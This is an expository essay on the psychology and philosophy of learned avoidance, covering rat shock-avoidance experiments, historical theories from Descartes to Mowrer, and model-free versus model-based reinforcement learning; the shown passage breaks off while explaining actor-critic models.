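# Does learned avoidance need a represented goal, or can it run on mechanical traces?

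## What is in dispute when an animal learns to avoid harm

Learned avoidance is behaviour that an animal acquires through experience of harm and that prevents or reduces its later contact with that harm. A sheep that stays away from an electric fence after touching it once shows learned avoidance, as does a person who stops eating a dish that made them ill. Laboratory research on the subject began in earnest in the late 1930s, when, as *The birth, death and resurrection of avoidance* (2017) recounts, psychologists hoped it would help them understand uncontrollable fear and anxiety. For much of the time since, they have disagreed about what the animal learns. Some explanations require only a lasting change in the body or brain that makes a certain cue trigger a certain response. Others hold that the animal has some grasp of the harm, or of the safety it could reach, and responds in order to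 get the outcome it prefers.

The standard case is a rat in a box with two compartments. *Heterogeneity in signaled active avoidance learning* (Galatzer-Levy, Moscarello and colleagues, 2014) describes a typical version, in which the box is about 51 centimetres long and a metal divider with a small opening splits it in half. On the first trial, a tone sounds for 15 seconds and a one-second shock to the feet follows, whatever the rat does. On later trials, if the rat crosses to the other side during the tone, the tone stops at once and no shock comes. If it stays, it receives a 0.7-milliamp shock through the floor until it crosses, or for at most 15 seconds. Only crossing during the tone counts as avoidance, because crossing during the shock is escape from harm that has already begun. The rats had 30 trials a day, about two minutes apart.

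At first, the rat freezes when the tone sounds. Over the trials it starts to cross instead, and it is shocked less and less often. Laughlin, Moloney and colleagues (2020) report in *Reducing shock imminence eliminates poor avoidance in rats* that most animals in such boxes learn to prevent more than 80% of the scheduled shocks, while roughly a quarter go on freezing and seldom cross. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found similar variation when they trained 81 rats for three days and another 186 for five. In the two groups, respectively, 22% and 25% of the rats had learned the response by the end of the first day, and 20% and 16% never learned it. Most of the rats that learned improved suddenly. A connection that strengthens gradually and then passes a threshold would produce such a jump, so the jump doesn't show that the rat has suddenly understood the arrangement.

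Laughlin and colleagues used yoked controls to test whether rats simply run about more after a few shocks. A yoked rat gets the same signals and shocks as its partner, but its own crossings change nothing. With a warning noise that lasted four minutes, every rat in control of its own shocks came to avoid all of them, while the yoked rats ended up crossing on average less than once in five trials. So rats cross because of what crossing has done for them in the past. The dispute is over whether they also know what crossing does.

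On one explanation, the rat happened to cross during the tone early in training, something favourable followed, and the connection between hearing the tone and crossing grew stronger. After enough repetitions, the tone triggers crossing much as a tap below the knee triggers a kick, and nothing inside the rat needs to represent the shock. On the other explanation, the rat hears the tone, expects a shock, knows that crossing will prevent it, and crosses because it would rather avoid the shock. If it lost the expectation, the knowledge or the preference, it would have no reason to cross. In philosophy, *Two kinds of purposive action* draws much the same distinction between responses that associations explain and actions that make sense only in light of the agent's purpose.

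Choosing between these explanations is harder for avoidance than for food-seeking. A rat that presses a lever for food gets a pellet, which could strengthen a connection, but a rat that successfully avoids a shock gets nothing. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes how this was a problem for the behaviourists who dominated psychology at the time, since they could not accept that something that had not happened could cause behaviour. Either some other event, such as the end of the tone, must strengthen the connection, or the rat must register that the shock is missing, which seems to require that the rat expected it.

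### Reflexes, habits and goal-directed actions

A reflex is an unlearned response to a fixed class of stimuli. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* gives withdrawal from a painful stimulus as an example. In Pavlovian learning, a cue that regularly precedes an important event comes to trigger a response, regardless of what the response achieves. A rat that freezes at a warning tone has learned in this way. In instrumental learning, a response becomes more or less frequent because of its consequences.

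Early researchers took avoidance to be Pavlovian. Vladimir Bekhterev's dogs lifted a leg at a signal that had preceded shock, and he treated the movement as a conditioned reflex like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs. Krypotos and colleagues point out two differences. The experimenter chose the leg movement, whereas salivation is a dog's natural response to food. And an avoidance response cancels the shock, while Pavlov's dogs got their food whether they salivated or not. Still, Pavlovian learning can apparently produce a tendency to avoid by itself. In an experiment by Krypotos and colleagues, people saw one shape that a shock always followed and another that it never followed. The experimenters then removed the electrodes and gave a reaction-time task in which responses had no effect on the shapes. People were still quicker to avoid the shape that had been followed by shock, and to approach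 the other, than to do the reverse. But this was a small difference in speed, which is a much weaker effect than an animal crossing a box thirty times a day.

In active avoidance, the animal must do something to prevent the harm, such as crossing to another compartment, while in passive avoidance it must hold back. Krypotos and colleagues describe passive avoidance in a rat placed in a brightly lit compartment next to a dark one. Because rats prefer the dark, it enters the dark compartment, where it receives a shock, and afterwards it stays in the light. The debate has centred on active avoidance, partly because a rat that is holding back looks the same as one that is merely frozen.

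An outcome is whatever follows a response, such as a shock, the absence of one, or a signal of safety. A stimulus-response link is a learned connection by which a cue triggers a response without any record of the outcome. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe how this idea was compared in the first half of the twentieth century to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought this comparison was too simple. Rats that had explored a maze without any reward later learned the way to a reward faster than rats new to the maze, which suggested to him that they had formed a map of it while exploring.

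A habit is a learned response that runs on a stimulus-response link, so the current value of its outcome does not affect it. Bouton (2021) writes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that an animal performs a habit without its goal "in mind". The link forms because crossing has good consequences, but it contains no information about them. The results from the yoked rats are therefore consistent with both explanations. According to Dolan and Dayan, a goal-directed action depends both on the animal's knowledge of what the response causes and on its wanting that outcome at the moment of choice.

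Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn from reward and punishment, has a parallel distinction. Let Q(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and suppose that a shock counts as −10 and quiet as 0. In model-free learning the learner keeps one number for each action and nudges it after every trial:

new Q = old Q + α × (result − old Q)

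Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. After some shocks, Q(tone, stay) has fallen towards −10 and Q(tone, cross) is near 0, so the learner crosses. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* compares the stored numbers to a look-up table. They record how good or bad an action has proved, but not what it leads to.

Model-based control uses two kinds of stored knowledge, which *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* separates: where each action leads, and how good it is to be there. For the rat these might be "staying during the tone leads to shock", "crossing leads to quiet", "shock is worth −10" and "quiet is worth 0". The learner works out the value of each action from these when it has to choose:

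Q(*s*, *a*) = sum over possible next situations *s′* of [probability that *a* leads to *s′*] × [value of *s′*]

Both learners value staying at −10 and crossing at 0, so both cross and an observer cannot tell them apart. Their behavior diverges if the shock stops being aversive through experience outside the task. The model-based learner updates the shock's value, and both actions then come out at 0, so it no longer prefers crossing. The model-free learner still values staying at −10, so it keeps crossing until it has stayed and experienced the new outcome. Revaluation tests use this difference to tell the two learners apart.

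Many researchers treat model-free learning as the modern theory of habit. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* notes that the two are alike on the main point, that past rewards rather than present goals govern the response. They differ in that a model-free learner compares stored values, while a bare stimulus-response link has none. But a stored value does not represent a particular outcome, since a value of −10 could have come from a shock, a loud noise or a bad smell.

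### The cue, the harm and the goal

Whether the rat represents anything is too loose a question. Even a rat whose avoidance runs on a stimulus-response link must have some internal state that occurs when the tone sounds and not when a door slams, or the tone could not trigger the avoidance. Neither side has reason to deny that the rat represents the cue in this thin sense.

To represent the harm, the rat must also have some state that stands for the shock before the shock occurs. A rat that freezes at the tone may have such a state, but freezing does not prove it, because the tone could be linked to freezing directly.

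A goal representation is an internal state that stands for an outcome and guides action because of the outcome's value to the agent. The outcome may be the absence of shock, or perhaps the quiet on the far side of the box. An animal can represent the harm and still lack a goal. For example, a tone might make a rat think of shock, and that thought might trigger crossing through a learned link. This rat anticipates harm but does not represent what crossing brings about, so it fits neither explanation neatly. If the shock became milder, the rat might well cross less, simply because a weaker expectation is a weaker trigger. It would then look goal-directed to anyone who tested whether value matters but not whether the rat knows the consequences of crossing.

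Whether a rat has a goal is a separate question from what it consciously feels. *The birth, death and resurrection of avoidance* proposes that freezing, avoidance actions and avoidance habits each depend on their own circuits, that these circuits control behaviour nonconsciously, and that other circuits give rise to felt fear. This theory is disputed, but it is at least coherent, because a state could represent safety and steer the rat towards it without the rat feeling anything. A rat might also be terrified of the tone and still cross purely out of habit. Saying that the rat crosses "because it is afraid" therefore leaves open whether it has a goal.

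The dispute is about what the lasting changes in a rat's brain do, not about whether something beyond the physical brain guides the rat. A trace is a lasting physical change left by experience that alters later responses without needing to stand for any outcome. If a rat knows that crossing prevents shock, experience must have changed its brain in some lasting way, so a rat with a goal has physical changes too. de Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that associative links, which stimulus-response theorists used to explain habits, can also explain action that comes from belief and desire. In some of the theories they discuss, the thought of an outcome calls up the response that has produced it before. In others, the animal first considers a response and then what would follow from it. Either way, the links include the outcome, unlike a link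 from tone to crossing. The contrast is between two kinds of mechanism, and in principle one could find out which kind a given rat has by looking closely enough.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about the rat tend to slide between these:

- Some learned avoidance runs on traces alone, with no state that represents a goal.
- All learned avoidance runs on traces alone.
- This avoider, at this stage of its training, represents a goal.

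The claim that learned avoidance *requires* a represented goal covers every case, so one clear case of avoidance that runs on traces alone would refute it. That case could come from a very simple animal, as long as its behavior really is learned avoidance. But it would be almost no evidence about the rat in the box, which might have a goal even if other creatures manage without one. Likewise, one clear case of goal-directed avoidance would refute the claim that all avoidance runs on traces alone, but it wouldn't show that avoidance requires a goal. Both claims could be false, and the evidence from rats makes that seem quite likely.

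The third claim includes the stage of training because the same animal's behaviour can shift between goal-directed and habitual. *Devaluation of response-produced safety signals reveals circuits for goal-directed versus habitual avoidance* (2024) reports that after moderate training, male rats were sensitive to a loss in value of the cue that signalled safety, but after overtraining they no longer were. In work with food, Bouton describes how practice can turn an action into a habit, and how a surprising reward or a change of surroundings can turn it back. The amount of practice alone does not determine whether an action becomes a habit. In one of his laboratory's procedures, lever-pressing was still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewarded responses, whereas in another, about 360 can be enough for a habit.

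Goal-directed and habitual control may also operate in the same task. In *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion*, 443 people learned to respond to cues for unpleasant sounds. After a sound had lost its unpleasantness, responses to its cue fell relative to responses to a cue for a sound that was still unpleasant, but people still responded to it more than to a cue that had never signalled a sound. This could mean that each person was partly goal-directed and partly habitual, but it could equally be an average over some people who were wholly goal-directed and others who were wholly habitual.

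It is also hard to show that an animal avoids harm through traces alone. The usual evidence is that the animal keeps responding after the outcome has lost its value. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a goal-directed action will look like a habit if the experimenter has not really removed that value. A rat that still dislikes the shock a little has a good reason to keep avoiding it. Persistence alone is therefore weak evidence that no goal is present. Stronger evidence would come from a mechanism simple enough for researchers to follow from cue to movement and check whether any part of it represents the outcome.

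## The view that traces in the body are enough

René Descartes proposed a mechanism for learned avoidance about three centuries before psychologists began studying it in rats. Marin Mersenne had asked him whether beauty has an essence. In a letter of 18 March 1630 (*Selected Correspondence of Descartes*, 2013), Descartes replied that beauty depends on the listener, because a tune stirs up ideas in memory. People who have enjoyed dancing to a tune want to dance when they hear a similar one. Someone who has suffered a misfortune every time he heard a galliard, a lively dance, will be sad when he hears one again. Descartes was so sure of this that he thought a dog whipped five or six times to the sound of a violin would howl and run away as soon as it heard the music again.

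As far as McNamee and Parker know (*Descartes' dogs*), Descartes never tried his idea of whipping a dog to the sound of a violin. They compare the idea to Pavlov's conditioning experiments, and the comparison is fair. The dog does not have to discover that running helps, because the whip already makes it howl and run, and the violin comes to have the same effect.

### How the violin makes the dog run

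The letter gives no mechanism, but Descartes supplied one in *Treatise on the Human Being*, which he held back after the Church censured Galileo and which was published only after his death. In it he imagines a machine made of earth, which God makes as much like us as possible but at first without a soul. Its working fluid is the "animal spirits", the finest parts of the blood, which are wholly material despite their name. They flow from the pineal gland, near the middle of the brain, through pores and down the nerves to the muscles, whose shape they change to move the limbs. Descartes compared this to the fountains in the royal gardens, where a visitor who steps on a certain flagstone sends water down a certain pipe and makes a figure of Neptune come forward with his trident.

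A fountain like this has only reflexes, since the same flagstone always moves the same figure. To learn, the machine needs passages that change with use. Descartes thought that the spirits also push into the inner part of the brain, where they widen the gaps between the fibres. In his account, they trace their pattern there more perfectly when the flow is stronger, longer or more frequent. Curry (2018), in *Cartesian Critters Can't Remember*, quotes his comparison of this part of the brain to a linen cloth pierced by needles. Some of the holes stay open, and those that close reopen easily.

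The mechanism also has to join one pattern to another. Descartes held that when some pores reopen, others reopen with them, especially if they have often opened together and seldom apart. This is why someone who sees two eyes and a nose also imagines a forehead and a mouth, and why seeing fire reminds us of heat. Emanuela Scribano, in a chapter of Antoine-Mahut and Gaukroger's *Descartes' Treatise on Man and its Reception* (2016), applies the principle to the dog. The whip and the violin repeatedly open two sets of pores together. Later, when the violin reopens its own set, the whip's set reopens too, and the spirits run down the same nerves as before. Louis de La Forge, who wrote notes for the treatise, explicitly described this last stage, in which spirits passing again through the same pores flow into the same muscles and start the same actions.

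Descartes compared the brain's traces to the folds that remain in a sheet of paper and make it easier to fold the same way again. He did not think that the brain stores pictures. In 1640 he told Mersenne that one fold would do for all things that resemble each other, and that a lute player has part of his memory in his hands. Sutton's *Memory* describes this as a system in which many traces lie in the same material and remembering means rebuilding a pattern of motion.

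If the violin only restarts the howling and running, the dog has a stimulus-response link. But just as seeing two eyes and a nose brings back the brain's pattern for a mouth that is out of sight, the violin might bring back the pattern for the whipping before any whip falls. That pattern would be a fair candidate for a representation of harm. Even so, the dog would have no goal, because nothing in the mechanism records what running achieves.

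### Whether such a dog remembers

Scholars disagree about whether Descartes thought animals remember. Sutton believes he did, and that he allowed genuine memory in bodies without souls. Descartes wrote in the treatise that the most noteworthy effect of memory is that a soulless machine can imitate all the movements of real people.

The case against this reading relies mainly on letters that Descartes wrote to Antoine Arnauld in 1648. He remarked that poets often produce verses they have read elsewhere without remembering that they read them. The old traces help produce the verses, but the poet does not recognise them. Descartes thought such recognition needed the intellect, because no bodily trace could record that a thing had once been new. Scribano concludes that in Descartes's mature view, brain traces are memory only in a metaphorical sense. Curry takes a middle position, in which the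 brain must reconstruct a particular experience and the mind must recognise it for someone to remember it. On this view, animals cannot remember, although they have the machinery of memory.

Defenders of animal memory point to Descartes's late account of wonder, in which something new makes the spirits flow in an unusual way. The brain might then mark novelty by itself. Curry replies that the mark would fade with repetition, so the best-learned things would become the hardest to recognise.

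This dispute matters little for avoidance, since all sides accept that the dog would run. Curry treats the dog's running as a habit, like other acquired skills. Scribano gives the example of a person who pulls a hand back from a cactus because seeing the plant reactivates the traces of an earlier sting. On any of these readings, an animal can benefit from past harm without recognising it as past.

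Descartes also needed a reason to think that real dogs work this way. Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, reconstructs his case as an argument from probability. In this reconstruction, mechanical causes are enough to explain everything animals do except behaviour that seems reasoned, and experiments suggest that this behaviour is mechanical too. We shouldn't assume the existence of anything our explanations don't need, so we shouldn't assume that animals have souls.

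Newman emphasises that for Descartes the same behaviour can have different causes. The last domino in a row falls the same way whether a lever or a person tips the first. This is a good reply to Montaigne, who argued that animals must have faculties like ours because they behave as we do. But it also means that behaviour alone cannot show that a mind is absent, so Descartes has to rely on the mechanical explanation being simpler. Even if he succeeds in ruling out a soul, he has not ruled out a represented goal, because a dog made entirely of matter could still have a physical record of what running achieves.

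### Sticks, whips and a dog that begs

Gottfried Leibniz used a similar example in section 26 of his *Monadology* (1714). When people show dogs a stick, he wrote, the dogs remember the pain it caused them and whine or run away. He thought memory lets animals connect perceptions in a way that imitates reason but differs from it. When they notice something like what they noticed before, they expect whatever came with it then. Leibniz added that one strong impression can have the effect of a long habit, and that people act this way three-quarters of the time. His dog expects pain, which he did not think a machine could do, because he held that mechanism cannot explain perception. But he did not suggest that the dog works out what running away will achieve.

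David Hume argued that people's inferences from experience rest on custom, just as animals' do. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he wrote that a dog infers from its master's tone of voice that he is angry, and foresees its punishment. In section IX of the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he wrote that experience makes a dog fear pain when someone lifts the whip. Hume also claimed that if a beating followed one sign for some time and then a different one, the dog would change its conclusion to match its latest experience. This is probably true, but it would also be true if one stimulus-response link faded while another grew, so it doesn't show what the dog learns from experience.

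Hume thought that the sign calls up a lively idea of the pain in the dog's mind. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, he borrowed the picture of animal spirits running into neighbouring traces in the brain to explain how one idea calls up another. So a theory can include both a trace mechanism and a represented harm, as Hume's account of the dog does.

In his *Discourse on the Nature of Animals* (1753), the naturalist Buffon considered a harder case, a hungry dog that does not dare to touch a piece of food but makes all kinds of movements to get it from its master's hand. The dog looks like a man who wants to steal but holds back for fear of punishment. Buffon thought that vibrations in the brain could explain all of this. The food produces a vibration of appetite, and because snatching food has brought pain in the past, it also brings back a vibration of pain. The two push the dog in opposite directions,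 so it stays where it is. But a third vibration, from the master's hand giving it the food, has often accompanied them. Nothing opposes this one, so the dog turns to its master.

This explanation is ingenious because it produces something that looks like a plan from three traces and a balance of forces. But it is weak because it could fit almost anything the dog did. If the dog had snatched the food, Buffon could have said that appetite was stronger than pain, and he had no way of measuring either in advance.

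In his *Treatise on Animals* (1755), Étienne Bonnot de Condillac attacked Buffon's view that animals feel but do not think. He argued that feeling alone would not keep animals alive, because they also have to know what to seek and what to flee, and for that they must compare, judge and remember.

Condillac agreed that animals, like people, do many things without thinking. But he held that reflection guides a habit while it is forming, after which the habit runs by itself. His example was a geometer who avoids obstacles as he crosses Paris while thinking about a problem. The male rats that were sensitive to the value of a safety signal after moderate training, but not after overtraining, showed a similar pattern. If Condillac was right, finding that a well-trained animal runs on traces is little evidence of how it first learned.

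### Links that keep no record of the reward

In work published in 1898, Edward Thorndike turned the question into an experimental one by putting hungry cats in boxes with food outside. The cats could open the boxes by, for example, pulling a loop. They clawed and scrambled until they happened to make the right movement, and over many trials their escape times fell gradually and unevenly. Thorndike thought that a cat that understood the box would have improved suddenly and for good. He also found that moving the animals' limbs through the correct action did not teach them to do it.

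Thorndike stated the law of effect in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). A response becomes more firmly connected with a situation when satisfaction closely follows the response, and less firmly connected when discomfort does. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the more the connection changes. Under this law, food strengthens the link between the puzzle box and pulling the loop, but the cat keeps no record of the food, so a cat that no longer wanted it should still pull.

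The law of effect can explain simply why the rat in the two-compartment box learns to cross. Shock follows staying, which weakens the link between the tone and staying, and eventually the rat crosses instead. On this account, the absence of a shock does not have to cause anything. But the explanation depends entirely on the half of the law that concerns discomfort, and Thorndike later lost confidence in that half. In experiments he reported in 1932, people chose between possible meanings of a word and were told "right" or "wrong". "Right" strengthened their choices, while "wrong" did little to weaken them. Being told "wrong" is much milder than an electric shock, so these results do not rule the explanation out. The alternative is that something satisfying follows a successful crossing, which is relief from fear according to two-process theory.

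### Hull's small anticipatory response

In 1929 the stimulus-response theorist Clark Hull pointed out a further problem. To fully succeed, a learned defensive response must happen early enough to prevent the injury. But then the warning signal occurs without the injury, and a signal that keeps occurring alone gradually stops triggering the response. The animal should therefore stop avoiding, get hurt and have to learn again. Descartes's account of the dog has the same problem. If the dog always gets away before the whipping starts, the violin keeps reopening its own pores without the whip, and the connection between violin and whip should weaken.

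In papers of 1930 and 1931, Hull also described how stimulus-response links could produce purpose. Suppose a hungry rat runs through a maze and eats at the end. Eating is a response, and it becomes linked to the stimuli present at the time, including the rat's hunger. The rat was also hungry at the start of the maze, so after some training, hunger tends to trigger eating there too. The rat cannot eat there, but it can make small parts of the response, such as slight chewing movements or salivation. Hull called this the anticipatory goal reaction, or rG. It produces a sensation, sG, which is present as the rat makes each turn on the way to the food and so becomes a cue for those turns. Hull proposed that this internal cue is what we call a guiding idea or purpose.

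A version for avoidance would replace chewing with a flinch. The flinch, which is part of the rat's reaction to shock, would begin to occur at the tone, and the sensation of flinching would become a cue for crossing.

Hull's account gives the rat a mechanical stand-in for the goal. The internal cue comes from the response to a particular outcome, so it can differ between food and water. It occurs before the outcome and affects which way the rat goes. In these respects it resembles a representation of the outcome. But the links run from the maze to chewing and from the sensation of chewing to turning, and none of them records that a certain turn leads to food.

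The difference would show if the food lost its value. If the rat ate the same food somewhere else and became ill, the old cues in the maze should still trigger the small chewing movements, and these should still trigger the turns, so the rat should run as before until it tasted the food again. Feeding the rat until it is full would be a less useful test. The rat would run more slowly because hunger helps to trigger the chewing, but hunger could also be a cue in an ordinary stimulus-response link, so a rat with no internal cue from chewing might slow down too.

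The idea that the cue is an actual bodily movement also has a problem. If salivation helps guide an animal to food, it should begin before the animal starts working for the food. Robert Rescorla and Richard Solomon reviewed the recordings in 1967 and found that neither consistently came first. Hull's theory could still be right if the anticipatory response took place inside the brain, but then it would be harder to say how that response differs from the expectation he was trying to replace.

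### Grey Walter's conditioned machines

The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots in Bristol that moved towards light and backed away from obstacles. He called them tortoises. In 1951 he described a learning circuit called CORA, short for Conditioned Reflex Analogue. He used it to make a learning machine, *Machina docilis*.

The robot already backed off and turned when touched. To train it, Walter could sound a whistle just before something knocked its shell. The circuit prolonged the whistle's effect so that it overlapped with the start of the knock, and added up these overlaps over repeated pairings. When the total reached a threshold, the circuit started an electrical oscillation that died away slowly. While the oscillation lasted, the whistle alone could make the robot back away.

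The oscillation is a trace because experience produces it and it changes later responses. No part of the process, from the whistle to the wheels, represents being safe or records what backing away achieves. The machine is therefore good evidence that a circuit can learn to avoid something without a goal.

This avoidance is very limited, however. Walter built in the response, and the robot learned only a new trigger for it. It would have learned just as well if backing away had never prevented a knock. By contrast, the rats described earlier that controlled their own shocks learned to cross, while their yoked partners seldom did. The robot also has Hull's problem, because if it always escapes the knock, nothing renews the oscillation and it forgets. It is also debatable whether a knock harms the robot at all, since only the designer decided that it should back away from one. Living things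 without a brain would be a better test of whether avoidance needs a goal, because injury is bad for them.

We can learn even less about dogs from the robot. We know it has no goal because we know how Walter wired it. Watching it back away from a whistle could not have shown us this, since a robot that predicted the knock and chose to avoid it might have moved in exactly the same way. No one has a comparable wiring diagram for a dog. A simple circuit shows that a dog could avoid a whip without a goal, but whether it does depends on what is in the dog's brain.

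## The view that fear and relief are enough

A trace theory of avoidance has to explain what strengthens the response when nothing follows a successful crossing. The absence of shock is an odd candidate, because shock is also absent while the rat eats, grooms and sleeps. The theory also has to solve Hull's problem, that a rat should gradually stop responding to the tone if it always avoids the shock in time.

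The psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer looked for an event that does happen when the rat crosses, and he settled on a drop in fear. His theory, which took its two-process form in 1947, works like this:

1. The tone comes before the shock several times, and by Pavlovian learning it begins to evoke fear.
2. The frightened rat moves about and at some point crosses.
3. Crossing ends the tone, so the fear falls.
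4. The fall in fear strengthens the link between the tone and crossing, as food would strengthen a link in a hungry rat.

On this theory, the rat is escaping from the tone. Krypotos and colleagues explain that Mowrer regarded the missing shock as only a by-product of that escape. The rat doesn't need to know that crossing prevents anything, and the event that strengthens the link is as real as getting a food pellet.

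Neal Miller showed in 1948 that rats can learn something new through relief from fear. He shocked rats in a white compartment and later put them back there without shocking them. They learned to turn a small wheel that opened a door to a black compartment, although turning the wheel had never saved them from a shock.

Leon Kamin then separated the two effects that crossing normally has, ending the signal and cancelling the shock. In his 1956 experiment, crossing ended only the signal for some rats and cancelled only the shock for others. Both groups avoided more than rats whose crossing did neither, and less than rats whose crossing did both. Ending the signal therefore matters, as Mowrer thought, but it can't fully explain avoidance, because cancelling the shock increased avoidance even when the signal continued.

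### Safety signals

Jerzy Konorski and Stefan Miller had already taken a different approach in experiments with dogs in Warsaw in the late 1920s. They sounded a cue and then put acid in a dog's mouth. On some trials they lifted the dog's leg during the cue and gave no acid. Eventually the dog lifted its leg by itself when it heard the cue.

Acid followed the cue alone, but not the cue together with the feeling of a bent leg. Under Pavlov's rules, a stimulus becomes an inhibitor if its presence regularly means that no harm will follow a warning cue. An inhibitor suppresses the reaction to that cue, and the feeling of the bent leg could become one. Later theorists developed this into safety-signal theory, which holds that an avoidance response is always followed by some stimulus that has come to predict the absence of harm. For the rat in the box, this could be the sight of the far compartment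 or the feeling of having just crossed. Such a stimulus can reduce fear and strengthen the response that produced it. This would explain the behavior of Kamin's rats that cancelled the shock without ending the signal.

Robert Rescorla tested the idea in dogs that had learned to keep jumping a barrier to postpone shocks. In an experiment he published with Vincent LoLordo in 1965, the dogs heard tones in separate sessions where they couldn't jump. Some tones preceded shock, and others signalled that no shock was coming. Back at the barrier, the dogs jumped faster when they heard a danger tone and more slowly when they heard a safety tone. In 1968 Rescorla reported the same slowing with a tone that the dogs' avoidance responses had produced during training. So an ordinary sound that follows successful avoidance comes to inhibit fear.

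In 1969, Ronald Weisman and James Litner showed that a safety signal can reward a response as well as inhibit fear. Their rats turned a wheel to postpone shocks. In separate sessions, the researchers first made a tone a safety signal. The rats then turned faster when the tone sounded only after fast turning, and slower when it sounded only after slow turning.

A rat could treat a safety signal as a goal, or the signal could just strengthen a stimulus-response link, as a food pellet can. One way to find out which has happened is to take away the signal's value after training.

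### Avoidance that outlasts fear

If an animal crosses a barrier because it is afraid, it should stop crossing once the fear is gone. Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne (1953) trained dogs to jump a barrier at a signal that had preceded intense shock, then turned the shock off permanently. Repeated signals without shock should have extinguished the fear, but the dogs kept jumping, many of them for 200 trials. Krypotos and colleagues count this result among the most damaging to Mowrer's theory.

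Solomon and Wynne replied in 1954 that the dogs' quick jumps protected their fear from extinction. A practised dog jumped within a couple of seconds, before fear had time to build up, so it never learned that there was nothing to be afraid of. If it was slow one day, it would become frightened, and the relief when it finally jumped would strengthen the jump again. This explains the persistence rather well, but it implies that on most trials the dog jumps without fear. The signal must then trigger the jump directly, and it is unclear what keeps that link strong between the occasional slow trials.

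Kamin, Brimer and Black measured fear separately from avoidance in 1963. They trained rats until they had avoided a set number of shocks in a row, from one to 27, and then sounded the warning signal while the same rats were pressing a lever for food. Frightened rats press less. The signal disrupted pressing most in rats that had avoided nine times in a row, and less in those that had reached 27. Fear had therefore declined in the rats that had learned to avoid best.

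Some fear remained even after 27 avoidances, and defenders of the theory could say that a little is enough. They could also question the measurements. Oxford University Press's textbook summary (*Chapter 10 Summary*) gives the reply that fear is a central state or expectancy, which outward signs may not reveal. For example, a rat that stops freezing in the two-compartment box may still be afraid. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* reports that freezing usually falls as rats improve in this box, where they can't cross while frozen. In a different task, rats avoid shock by standing on a platform, so they can freeze and still be safe. Freezing and avoidance rose together over two days of training in two of three experiments with that task.

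The problem with this reply is that if fear need not appear in freezing, in disrupted lever-pressing or in any other measure, no result could show that an animal avoids without fear. Some evidence from people also counts against tying avoidance so closely to fear. Therapists used to keep anxious patients in a feared situation until their fear had fallen because, on Mowrer's theory, leaving earlier would reward them for escaping. Krypotos and colleagues report that patients improved about as much when they left while their fear was still high.

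### Avoidance without a warning

In 1953, Murray Sidman removed the warning signal. In his procedure, free-operant avoidance, a rat can press a lever at any time. If it does nothing, it gets a brief shock at regular intervals, for example every five seconds. Each press postpones the next shock, for example by 20 seconds. A rat that presses at least once every 20 seconds gets no shocks, and many rats learn to avoid most of them. In Mowrer's theory, the rat must have something to fear and escape from, but here there seems to be nothing, because no tone starts or stops.

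The usual reply is that time itself acts as the warning. The rat is safe just after a press, but a shock gets closer as the seconds pass, so the bodily sensations that go with a long wait could become frightening. Pressing would replace them with the sensations of having just pressed, which are associated with safety. *A Transient Dopamine Signal Represents Avoidance Value* adds that the lever could also become a cue. In that paper's signalled task, dopamine began to rise shortly before the warning came on, which suggests that rats keep track of the time.

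In *Negative reinforcement as shock-frequency reduction* (1966), Herrnstein and Hineline tried to make this clock useless. They gave rats shocks at random times, and a press only lowered the overall rate. Suppose a shock comes with probability 0.3 in every two-second step, or nine a minute on average, and after a press the probability is 0.1, or three a minute. A shock may still come immediately after a press, and a long wait doesn't make one more likely. The experiment produced 15 learning curves from 16 rats. Some rats began pressing more at once and others only after a delay, and the improvement was abrupt in some and gradual in others.

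Herrnstein and Hineline took these results to show that a lower rate of shock can reinforce a response without any frightening cue. Their rats had no reliable warning, but they may have had an unreliable one, because shocks were less frequent on average just after a press than at other times. The sensations of having just pressed could therefore come to signal a somewhat lower risk of shock than those of not having pressed, which is all a safety-signal theory requires. Even if Herrnstein and Hineline were right, their results would give little support to the view that avoidance needs a represented goal, because a running average of recent shocks could strengthen or weaken pressing without the rat knowing what a press does.

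Later experiments suggest that avoidance doesn't depend on reducing the number of shocks either. Behaviorist Book Club's *Negative reinforcement without shock reduction* summarises an experiment by Hineline (1970) in which rats kept pressing a lever that delayed shocks without making them less frequent. The same site's *Negative reinforcement with shock-frequency increase* describes a 1976 experiment by Gardner and colleagues in which rats kept pressing when this delayed shocks by a few seconds, even though the total number of shocks went up.

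A simple rule would lead a rat to work for more shocks, even though this behaviour looks irrational. Suppose that harm counts for 10% less with each second of delay. A shock worth −1 now is then worth about −0.59 at five seconds away and −0.21 at 15 seconds away, so two shocks 15 seconds away count for less than one shock five seconds away. A rat that learned by this rule would press to delay the shocks and get more of them as a result.

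Avoidance can spread to cues that have never preceded a shock. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment by Augustson and Dougher in which people learned to sort eight arbitrary symbols into two groups. One symbol from the first group then preceded a shock, which people could avoid by pressing a button. They also pressed the button when they saw other symbols from that group. A simple link between the first symbol and the button can't explain this. But if seeing one symbol brings another to mind, it could also evoke the fear attached to it, much as Hume thought that a sign calls up the idea of pain.

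By the mid-1980s, avoidance had fallen out of favour as a way of studying anxiety, according to *The birth, death and resurrection of avoidance*. Defenders of two-process theory had reconciled it with most of the evidence against it by assuming hidden cues and hidden fear, but the theory did not explain precisely how fear could fade while avoidance persisted.

### The actor and the critic

Reinforcement learning supplied one. An actor-critic model has two parts, both of them model-free. The critic stores a value for each situation, which is roughly how good or bad things tend to be from there on. The actor stores a preference for each response in each situation, and the response with the higher preference is the likelier one. After each response, the model calculates a surprise:

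surprise = outcome + value of the new situation − value of the old situation

The model then multiplies the surprise by a learning rate and adds the result to two numbers, the value of the old situation and the preference for the response just made. A bad surprise lowers both numbers and a good one raises both.

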